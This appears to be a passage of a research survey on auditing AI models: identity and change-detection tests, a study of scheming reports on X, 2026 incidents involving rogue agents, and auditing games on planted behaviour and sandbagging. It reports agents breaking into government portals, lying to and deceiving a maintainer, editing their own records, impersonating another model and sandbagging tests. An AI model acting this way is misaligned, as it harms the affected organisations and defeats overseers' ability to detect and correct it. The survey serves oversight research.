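They instead look at which tools a model chooses. AI agents carry out tasks by calling tools, such as a program that adds an event to a calendar. The auditor gives the model a task, such as scheduling a meeting, and offers it several tools that do the same job under different names, in random order. Models have stable preferences among these tools. After 50 trials of each of 20 tasks, the auditor compares how often the model chose each tool with the frequencies for the reference.

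This method, AgentProv, distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 models and raised only one false alarm in 15 comparisons with altered system prompts. A longer prompt that told the model how to use tools caused two false alarms in six comparisons. AgentProv also detects substitution only when a fairly large share of requests is affected. When GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-4o, the test missed the substitution once the genuine model answered half of the requests. API-TAIL can often detect a provider that substitutes another model for only a tenth of requests, but it was tested only on open-weight models, because the auditor must run the claimed model to score each reply.

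### Obscure facts

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by asking for numerical facts that it only just knows. Most models will give the right year for a famous battle, and a model asked about something too obscure may give a different answer each time. The method uses questions in between, to which one model keeps giving the same answer, right or wrong, while others answer differently. If a model always says a minor bridge opened in 1931 when it opened in 1934, the error helps to identify it.

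The auditor collects such questions by querying the developer's official API, then asks them again to see how often the model's answers change. Claude Opus 4.6's answers changed on 4.3% of its 681 questions. To be cautious, KBF assumes the true rate is at the top of its likely range, here about 6%, and flags a reseller only if its answers differ from the stored ones significantly more often than that.

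The researchers tested 16 commercial models from eight families. They considered only substitutions that might tempt a reseller, which excluded swapping a model for one in a higher price tier. KBF caught all 155 of these substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. Those 16 comparisons alone are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 17%, but KBF also raised no false alarms in 28 later comparisons with newer models, or in 30 with changed system prompts, temperatures and added documents. Gao and colleagues' test raised 29 false alarms in those last 30 comparisons.

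To detect a substitution, KBF needs a larger share of replies to be replaced than API-TAIL does. With two rounds of questions, it reached 95% power when a low-cost substitute answered 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the models. When the substitute was in the same class as the claimed model, it had to answer 22% to 55% of requests for KBF to reach the same power.

On six reseller platforms, KBF flagged 7 of 28 endpoints, and six of the seven were advertised as Claude models. One endpoint advertised as Claude Opus 4.6 answered 47.9% of the questions differently from the official model, which is hard to explain by ordinary differences in settings. Two of the other flagged endpoints were close to the threshold. Fang and colleagues did not determine which models any of the resellers were running.

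### Closed models and the missing reference

All these identity tests need a trusted reference. For an open-weight model, the auditor can use the published weights. For a closed model sold by a reseller, the developer's official API can be the reference, as it was for KBF. But if OpenAI or Anthropic serves its own closed model, an outsider has no independent copy to compare it with. Comparing the official API with itself can't show that it runs the model the company described or tested.

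An outsider can still record the API's behaviour and check later whether it has changed. Recordings that begin on launch day can show that the model has since been altered, but not whether the right model was served at launch. Someone who tested the model before its release and kept the replies could make a stronger comparison.

A fall in a model's test score does not always mean that the model has become less capable. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early attempt to measure change, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's improved. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had criticised an earlier draft, which used only prime numbers and reported a much larger fall. They accepted that GPT-4's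 behaviour had changed, but not that the model had got worse. If a model switched from calling nearly every number prime to calling nearly every number composite, a test using only primes would make it appear to have lost an ability it never had. They also objected that the study counted code as faulty if the model had put formatting marks around it.

Testing for change also requires measuring how much an unchanged model varies. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the 2023 study found that the same version gave a different answer 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when asked again. The 2026 paper also describes a test of ChatGPT-5 by Kirgis and colleagues, who used the same API model name twice, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. The provider can assign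 a new version to such a name, so a finding like this doesn't show that anyone broke a promise.

### Tracking one API over time

Monitoring needs to be cheap, because an auditor has to repeat the test daily or hourly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the auditor sends the letter "x", asks for a single token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, partly because the provider processes each request together with other users' requests. The auditor therefore averages several readings for each token and uses a permutation test to compare the averages from two periods.

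In trials on altered open-weight models, this method could often detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found that changes were common. Endpoints run by the provider Fireworks changed nine times in the equivalent of 4.1 years of monitoring.

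The method needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter supplied. It also doesn't distinguish between a new model, a new system prompt and a new graphics chip, since any of these can change the log probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) shows how to detect model changes without log probabilities. At a temperature of zero, a model should always return its most likely token, but for some prompts two tokens are almost tied and the API alternates unpredictably between them. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so the API returns the same token every time. To find such prompts, the auditor sends random short inputs three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer.

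These ties become more useful as the change gets smaller. The paper proves that as the temperature approaches zero, a small change to the weights becomes increasingly easy to detect if two tokens are tied for most likely, but almost undetectable if one is clearly ahead.

The auditor then samples each tied prompt 50 times as a reference, and three times at each later check. Three replies to a single prompt aren't enough to show a change, because if the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will return the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore combined up to five prompts, and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. Over 23 days they found eight lasting changes among 53 endpoints. Together AI's public log confirmed one of them, the replacement of a Mistral model with a different one twice its size, but the other seven had no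 such direct confirmation.

In a wider survey of 131 endpoints, which excluded expensive ones, 78% had at least one usable prompt. The method failed on two endpoints because the provider hid the reasoning that came before the reply, so the auditor couldn't see the first token. OpenAI also encrypts its models' reasoning, so the same problem is likely to arise with some frontier models. A provider that wanted to cheat could easily recognise a strange one-token prompt and send it to the old model.

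### What response times reveal

An auditor can learn some things about a closed model's infrastructure without a reference copy, by generating both sets of data that the test compares. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used response times to find out which providers *cache* prompts, meaning they store the results of processing them. If a later prompt begins with the same words, the provider can reuse those results and reply sooner. If customers share a cache, a fast reply might reveal that someone else recently sent the same text.

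The researchers made prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else was likely to have sent. One account sent a prompt, then another sent a prompt with the same first 95%, and the researchers timed the second reply. For comparison, they timed replies to entirely new prompts. They collected 250 timings of each kind in random order, and concluded that a provider was caching only if a difference as large as the one they saw would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests. By changing which accounts sent the two prompts, they could tell whether the provider shared its cache within one organisation or among all customers.

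In September and October 2024, researchers detected caching at 8 of 17 providers, 7 of which shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the tests indicated sharing only within an organisation, as both companies had documented. After the researchers reported their results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation.

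The timings also showed that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which converts text into lists of numbers, replied faster to prompts that began like an earlier prompt but ended differently. A model can reuse its work on a shared beginning only if it processes each token without looking at later ones. The researchers concluded that, assuming the model is a transformer (the broad family of neural networks that includes chatbots), it has a *decoder-only* design, as chatbots do. OpenAI had not disclosed this.

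The timing test can miss caching. Gu and colleagues knew that DeepSeek was caching their prompts, because its API reports how many tokens came from the cache, but they found no significant difference in its response times. Other providers that showed no significant difference may therefore have been caching too. Gateways add a further complication. OpenRouter uses shared credentials, and Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, asks whether this could lead a provider to treat all of OpenRouter's users as one organisation and let them share caches that the provider meant to keep separate.

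## Traces that deployed AI leaves in the world

An auditor who tests a model through an API chooses the questions, so a model that behaves well in tests but badly in ordinary use could pass. Ordinary use also leaves traces that no auditor requested. Users post screenshots of strange replies, and agents submit code to public software projects and appear in the logs of websites they visit. Some of these traces come from models that companies have never released.

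### Screenshots and shared conversations

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, searched X for evidence of *scheming*, defined as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. It also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, in which a system goes against the intentions of its user or developer, conceals what it is doing, or both. An agent that deletes a folder against instructions therefore counts even if it reports the deletion immediately.

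In one incident, an agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages and ignored repeated orders to stop. In another, Claude Opus 4.6 twice confirmed that it had saved files to disk when it had not. The search had four steps:

1. Collect posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mention AI, contain a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared chat. This produced 3,391,950 posts.
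2. Have a cheap language model discard posts that are clearly irrelevant and keep doubtful ones. This left 183,420.
3. Have a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post with its images and score it from 0 to 9. Of these posts, 895 scored 5 or more.
4. Merge posts about the same event. This left 698 incidents.

The score measures how strong and credible the evidence is. A post gets a 4 if the behaviour is unusual but the evidence is incomplete or an innocent explanation remains plausible. It gets a 5 if a transcript or screenshot clearly shows behaviour that looks misaligned or covert and an ordinary error is a less plausible explanation. A post can still get a 5 if the evidence is partial, the matter is minor or there is some doubt about the source. A 7 requires strong, verifiable evidence of either significant misalignment or notable concealment. Claude was instructed to choose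 the lower score when uncertain.

| Score | Incidents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 516 |
| 6 | 152 |
| 7 | 29 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 |

About three quarters of the incidents only just qualified. A threshold of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and a threshold of 7 would have left 30.

To check the scoring, the researchers had two human experts and nine language models score the same 52 posts. They measured agreement with *quadratic weighted kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It penalises a four-point gap 16 times as heavily as a one-point gap. Kappa was 0.70 between the two humans, and 0.77 between Claude and the humans' consensus.

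Claude may not have been more reliable than the humans. The consensus was usually the average of two people's scores, which is steadier than either person's alone, and the researchers picked Claude because it did best on these same posts. They also chose the posts to include examples of each type of behaviour and posts they thought contained none. Raters who agree about clear cases can still disagree about whether a borderline post deserves a 4 or a 5, and most of the 698 incidents depend on that decision.

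Fifty-two posts are also too few to show how often Claude gives an innocent post a 5. If it did so for one in 400 of the 183,420 posts, about 460 of the 895 qualifying posts would be false alarms, yet a check on 52 posts would probably contain no such errors. The researchers looked into the background of some incidents, but most of the 698 have no ground truth.

### Whether incidents became more common

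The researchers found 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold rise. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening increased 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction increased 1.3-fold.

Scoring errors alone are unlikely to explain this. If Claude had wrongly given a 5 to a constant share of posts, false incidents would have risen only 1.7-fold, as the number of posts did.

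People may have become more willing to complain about AI. Shaffer Shane and colleagues fitted a model to the daily counts and estimated that they grew by about 47% a month. Controlling for the daily volume of both kinds of post lowered the estimate to the equivalent of roughly 27% a month, so more complaining seems to explain only part of the rise. However, these controls don't account for changes in what people attached to their posts. If users learned to include a full transcript instead of a cropped screenshot, some posts would move from a 4 to a 5 without any change in the models.

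Viral stories are harder to rule out. One story near the end of the period, about the agent that deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 of the 895 qualifying posts. Merging reduced those to one incident, but it could not remove cases that other users might not have reported if the story hadn't made the subject popular.

The merging also left some apparent duplicates. The study's appendix lists five posts about the coding tool Replit as separate incidents, although one is a round-up of several companies' failures and two look like later reports of events already on the list. One of those events seems to be a database deletion that the press covered in July 2025, before the study period. A few extra incidents hardly matter in a total of 698, but the researchers checked only groups of three or more posts by hand, so similar errors may remain.

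Some of the evidence may be fake, because anyone can edit a screenshot. A link to a shared chat is much harder to fake, since it opens a copy on the AI company's own site. Fakes could explain the rise only if they had multiplied much faster than other posts, which the study could not test.

The most plausible explanation is that people were using more agents. OpenClaw, a free framework for running them, came out in November 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released more capable models during the period. An agent that misunderstands an instruction can delete a database, where a chatbot would just give a bad answer, so the number of incidents could have grown fivefold even if no model had become more inclined to deceive.

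To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know how often people used AI without incident. The number of incidents found, *N*, is roughly

$$N = U \times r \times s$$

Here *U* is the number of times people used AI, *r* is the share of those uses in which the behaviour occurred, and *s* is the chance that someone noticed it and posted evidence on X that the search found. The study measures only *N*. If *U* grew 2.5-fold and *s* doubled, *N* would rise fivefold with no change in *r*. If *U* grew tenfold and *s* stayed the same, a fivefold rise in *N* would mean that *r* had halved.

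Shaffer Shane and colleagues liken their data to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Health authorities can compare the number of reports with the number of prescriptions, but only AI companies have the equivalent figures for their own products.

The value of *s* also varies with the behaviour. A user soon notices that a folder is missing but may never notice successful deception, so the method is worst at finding the most covert scheming. Even when a user notices something, the system's aim can remain unclear. For example, Claude Code deleted a company's online infrastructure, including 2.5 years of student work. According to the paper, a poor understanding of instructions might explain the more serious cases like this one.

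The study's strongest contribution is showing that several behaviours known from laboratory experiments also occur in ordinary use. It found many cases missing from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that depends heavily on news reports. As with donated feeds, the evidence comes from people who chose to share it, and X users who post about AI are not typical users.

### What agents leave on other people's systems

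Someone who posts a screenshot usually knows which product they were using, while a website owner can see what a visitor did but not whether an AI model was responsible, or which one.

On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, anyone can propose a change to a project by opening a *pull request*. Everyone can see the proposed code, the account that sent it and the discussion. But an agent can open an account under an invented name and edit its contributions later.

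A website's log typically records the time of each visit, the page requested, and the visitor's network address and browser name. A program can supply any browser name. The address may lead only to a company that rents out computers, or to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (September 2026) describes agents that used Tor and two cloud companies' addresses while posting on a small German wiki run by volunteers.

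The researchers also found about 18,000 posts in which those agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, shared answers to web-search tasks and exchanged ways around the restrictions on them. An agent's statement about its own identity is weak evidence. In one incident reported on X, a user asked an agent to start Claude Opus. The launch failed, and Kimi, the model already running, pretended to be Opus for seven hours. The wiki posts are stronger evidence because there were so many and they included details of the agents' tasks and working environment.

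Some services publish records of what their users do. One is urlquery.net, which scans web pages for security problems. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) identified about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents using the service to reach parts of the internet otherwise closed to them. It linked at least some of the activity to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI, and also found three attempts to hack public data providers. A few days later, *Researcher links 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal to OpenAI agents* (Riley, 2026) reported a similar finding.

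A follow-up, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), adds records from a Portuguese web archive. The agents appear to have probed many government sites aggressively and made two crude hacking attempts, both of which failed. The researchers found no case in these records of an agent reaching non-public information.

The urlquery activity went back to at least 6 March, more than six months before the researchers published their findings on 23 September. By then, they had learned from earlier incidents what to look for. Because people and ordinary programs also use such services, they described the scans as only "potentially" from agents and graded their evidence by confidence.

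A *decoy site*, or honeypot, avoids part of this problem. It exists only to attract intruders, so its owner can treat almost any visit as suspicious. The owner can also add a test to distinguish language models from simpler programs. For example, the login page could include an instruction, in text too faint for most people to notice, to type the name of the seventh month into a spare box. A simple program would leave the box empty or fill it with junk. A person who found the text would need several seconds to read it and reply. A visitor who entered "July" within two seconds would probably be using a language model.

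But a capable model might recognise a decoy, and decoys attract only agents looking for what they appear to offer. In several of the 2026 incidents, agents went to real sites in search of particular data, such as health statistics, so a decoy that imitated a bank would not have attracted them.

### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

In February, an agent running on OpenClaw proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts. After the project's maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it, the agent published a blog post that accused him of gatekeeping and prejudice. This was the only incident Claude scored at 8 in the study of posts on X.

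Shambaugh, the target, noticed what had happened and described it on his blog. Between 12 and 15 February, people on X were attributing it to an OpenClaw bot. The agent's owner later published its instructions, which did not explicitly call for such behaviour. The instructions are useful evidence of what the owner intended, but outsiders have only the owner's word that they are complete. The OpenClaw framework works with models from several companies, so knowing that the agent used it does not identify the model.

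In July, the student Sinan Can Demir noticed malicious code in a pull request to a public project called myNetwork. When he posted a warning, the AI agent that had opened the request denied it and used a second account, supposedly belonging to a German engineer, to support the denial. Demir told Reuters that he had taken the agent for a human "because it was clearly lying to me", according to Carrier Management (2026). After he ran the code in an isolated environment and examined it with Claude's help, the project's developer closed the request for security reasons (SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, 2026).

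The agent came from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI had given agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with full internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

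AISI found out on 28 July, three days after the activity began, when its security tools flagged data leaving through Tor. AISI could identify the model immediately because it was running the test. Demir didn't know he had been arguing with an AI until AISI contacted him.

The agent had also edited its earlier GitHub activity to make it look harmless. Reuters checked Demir's account against archived messages, but an investigator with only the live page might have seen the edited version. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly says that an agent can now alter the records investigators would later use as evidence.

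Also in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, Fortune reported in October. The tip was marked as spam, which limited the harm but also made it unlikely that anyone would ask who had sent it. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called unacceptable.

The delay was longer in Australia. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

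- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after a review of past evaluation and training runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. It said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours after the email arrived, the agency's staff found it in an inbox for tips from the public.
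- On 15 September, they confirmed that the weakness was real.

The agency heard about the breach 83 days after it happened. The public learned of it later in September (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The agent had tried and failed to get data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare before it entered the Medicare portal. Cable and colleagues found scans showing that agents had also targeted that institute on 20 and 21 June, but did not publish this until 23 September.

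Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was much quicker to detect an intrusion into its own systems between 11 and 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system that carried out many thousands of actions from a large number of short-lived computing environments. The company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial frontier models, but their safety filters blocked the attack data, so it switched to an open-weight model. It still did not know which model had powered the attack.

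OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the agents were its own. They had been trying to find answers to a cybersecurity test. The announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, according to Lowenstein Sandler, and it found three more incidents, the earliest from April, which none of the affected organisations had noticed.

| Incident | Who saw the trace first | Recognised as AI at the time? | Who attributed it | Delay |
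|---|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib, February | The maintainer | Yes, within days | Its owner came forward; model not established | Unclear |
| Three organisations, from April | Anthropic, in a later review | No; the organisations noticed nothing | Anthropic | Up to about three months |
| German wiki, May and June | The site's owner, who deleted posts | Unclear | Outside researchers, to OpenAI but not to a model | About ten weeks after the activity ended |
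| Medicare portal, June | OpenAI, in a later review | No sign that the agency noticed | OpenAI | Up to 54 days to find, 83 to tell the agency |
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | Yes | OpenAI, using both companies' records | About nine days |
| myNetwork, July | A student, then the maintainer | No, the student thought it was human | AISI | Three days |
| Philadelphia police, July | Unclear; the tip was marked as spam | No sign of it | Anthropic | About two months |

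### Detecting an agent and attributing it

People detected these agents mainly when they interfered with people's work. A maintainer has to read proposed code before accepting it, and a company whose servers are under attack has good reason to investigate. But an unwanted tip or a few odd requests to a statistics site can be mistaken for the junk that every public website receives.

Recognising that the visitor was an AI depended partly on how much the observer could see. Hugging Face could examine thousands of actions, whose number and pattern pointed to automation, much as response times of a few milliseconds do on a stock exchange. Demir had only a short argument with two accounts to go on, and human users also lie and invent supporters online.

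Attributing the activity to a particular model was much harder. In these cases, every identification of the model came from the organisation that had been running it. Outside researchers linked the wiki posts and some of the scans to OpenAI, but they relied on the agents' own statements and similarities to earlier activity.

The Hugging Face case shows why records from both sides matter. According to OpenAI's later technical report, its security staff received an alert on 19 July about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems, which at first seemed unrelated. The next day, they found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Each clue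 alone could have had another explanation, but together they tied the two sets of records to the same event.

Access to inside records had not been enough by itself. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had traced suspicious network activity to agents taking the same kind of test, and decided they did not need to stop it. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said of the incidents involving the companies and AISI that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored" (Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*).

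Identity tests such as KBF would have done little to help Hugging Face, since an intruder doesn't normally answer a tester's questions. A decoy site might be able to ask a visiting agent such questions, but no outsider had reference answers from the model that did most of the damage, an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

Outsiders can still provide useful evidence when they detect an incident but cannot tell whose AI caused it. Hugging Face published its account before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own agents, and OpenAI's announcement then led Anthropic to find three incidents that nobody had noticed. But such reports help only if developers search their records and tell others what they find. The researchers who found the wiki posts believe that OpenAI already knew about them and had said nothing. A website owner cannot tell from server logs whether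 a developer is withholding what it knows, so attribution depends on the developer disclosing it, either voluntarily or under a legal duty to report.

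## Experiments with planted hidden behaviour

Even a developer may not know what its model aims at, so researchers rarely have ground truth about aims. They can create it by planting an aim or habit in a model and challenging other people to find it. In an *auditing game*, a red team trains the model, often teaching it to deny the habit when asked. A blue team then investigates with a set level of access, such as queries alone or queries plus the model's weights. Because the red team knows the answer, the organisers can score the blue team's conclusions and measure how much each kind of access helps.

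### The 2025 game

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit biases in *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's replies during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. A reward model can be biased, for example, by giving higher scores to replies with some irrelevant feature.

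*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden aim. One of the successful techniques used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks down a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) into features that people can interpret. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that direct questioning had a 0% success rate under realistic conditions.

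Four teams are too few to compare tools, and people can't play again once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore describes AI agents that played the same game many times. A single agent found the aim in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents run in parallel raised the rate to 42%. The researchers had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

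The tools key to winning were interpretability tools, which examine the model's internal workings, and semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by meaning. Someone who uses a model through an API has access to neither the activations nor the training data.

In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent combined internal evidence with queries. Its interpretability tools suggested that the target model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then asked for travel advice about Switzerland, and the model recommended packing bottled water. This answer confirmed the habit, which is part of the model's rule, but an agent also had to find the model's hidden goal to win the game.

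### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to test auditing tools on many models. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and passing off fake solutions to impossible programming problems. To plant each behaviour, they trained one version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and another on 40,000 invented documents that described it.

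Sheshadri and colleagues then trained each model not to admit the behaviour, again in two ways. The first used examples of evasive replies, and the second, called KTO, also penalised admissions. This gave 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). Before this training, models that had learned the behaviour from documents admitted it on about 51% of test prompts, and those that had learned it from conversations admitted it on about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

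The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model and set the target's system prompt, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It finished with ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It made 16 attempts on each model with each tool.

Three of the tools use unusual prompt formats. In *prefilling*, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. In *user sampling*, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. In *text completion*, the model continues text without any chat format. The researchers also tried each tool with a second AI model that generated many varied prompts for the auditor.

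| Tool added to ordinary chat | Needs the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Petri, a program that runs many test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing prompts | No | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with a second model writing prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing prompts | No | 58.0% |
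| Altering the activations to encourage honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

One model with a planted behaviour gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this in ordinary chat because it had no reason to say that it worked for Anthropic. When the agent had user sampling and a second model to write prompts, the target produced messages from users who claimed to work there. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different AI companies. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

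The average of 58.0% combines very different results across models. Text completion succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, perhaps because it resembles that training. On models trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate across tools was 22.2%.

### Queries compared with internal access

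The best query tools in AuditBench clearly outperformed the tools that used the model's internals, but later internals-based tools caught up. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of models with known planted behaviours to train a small add-on that would get each model to describe its own. They then attached it to AuditBench's models, which they had not used in training. An auditor with this tool succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier tool that needed internals.

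They report 53% for the best query tool, but AuditBench's own paper reports 58.0%, so the lead may be only one point. *WaXup* (2026) has since made such add-ons produce correct descriptions more often by including merged versions of the training models.

Another improved tool adjusts a model's activations to make its replies more honest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that auditors using it succeeded about 83–91% of the time on the models that had learned from documents. Text completion had already reached 83–87% on the same models. On AuditBench, internal access therefore now works about as well as the best queries, but not clearly better.

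Queries also worked better in an earlier experiment. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) planted secrets in models, such as a hidden word or the user's gender. The most effective technique overall was prefilling, in which the auditor began the model's reply with a phrase such as "My secret is" and the model often completed the sentence. Tools that read the model's activations also helped, but less.

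Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested when access to a model's internals reveals something that the model's own words don't. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain the rule correctly, some learned no explanation, and some learned to give a false one. An automated auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

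When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were missing or false, tools that measured how strongly each fact influenced the decision improved the auditor's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. These results suggest that queries do well on AuditBench partly because unusual prompts can still get the models to describe what they learned.

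The results don't directly contradict those of the 2025 game. AuditBench's auditing agent had no training data to search and was looking for a single behaviour, whereas the 2025 teams were looking for an aim behind many habits. The agent also often failed to use good evidence. For the model that faked programming solutions, a sparse autoencoder picked out features related to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general coding questions. A skilled human might have followed up the clue.

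Some "query-only" methods also require access that most API users don't have. Cywiński and colleagues include techniques such as having the model complete a half-written user message, which they describe as non-standard access. Outsiders whose API accepts only ordinary chat messages can't use AuditBench's three best query tools. Ordinary chat alone revealed the planted behaviour 35.5% of the time.

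### Games with innocent models

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark measures an auditor's detection rate but not its false-alarm rate. An attempt can count as successful even if it includes nine wrong guesses. Two other games included models with no planted behaviour.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that Britain's AISI ran about *sandbagging*, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Two of the five models underperformed unless a password appeared in the prompt. The password provided the ground truth, because a model that improves when given the password must already have had the ability. The other three models did not sandbag, but the red team gave some of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

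The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading test transcripts, trying prompts and checking activations for signs of deception. It judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three innocent models. It then had another 80 person-hours, during which it could also train the models. Training on a single correct test answer restored a sandbagger's full performance, but similar training sometimes improved innocent models too. The blue team finished with two correct verdicts out of five.

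Queries failed here because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model. To an auditor without the password, a good imitation looks almost the same as a model that really is weak. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* concludes that the more promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get. Shenoy and colleagues later applied their add-on to the two sandbaggers. Claims of sandbagging appeared in 33.0% of their replies, but also in 15.8% of replies from comparable models that did not sandbag.

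Queries worked much better on models that made no attempt to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and kept two innocent versions. An automated tester using Anthropic's usual audit settings held about 2,100 conversations, either with each model or in total. A researcher then reviewed the results and correctly identified all five models within two hours.

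The automated summary and scores had exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The tester had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but that evidence was hard to find among thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder faults. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Monitoring a widely used model would involve far more text, so this problem would probably be worse.

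These games are too small to establish a false-alarm rate. Even with no false accusations against two innocent models, the true rate could be as high as 78%.

### Whether planted behaviour is realistic

Critics of these experiments argue that planted behaviour may be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models before and after training on a narrow subject. Even when the models processed unrelated web text, the differences in their activations revealed the subject, such as cake baking. Compared with agents that could only send prompts, an agent that could see these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training and over 30 times as good at identifying the details.

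Mixing unrelated material into the training data removed most of these traces, but sometimes also weakened the planted behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training more thoroughly by planting three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in seven ways. They adjusted the training so that each habit appeared about equally often, but how easily internal tools could find a habit still varied greatly. Habits were often harder to find when the researchers worked them into the model's normal training data, which is more realistic. They were generally harder still to find in a second model trained to imitate the first.

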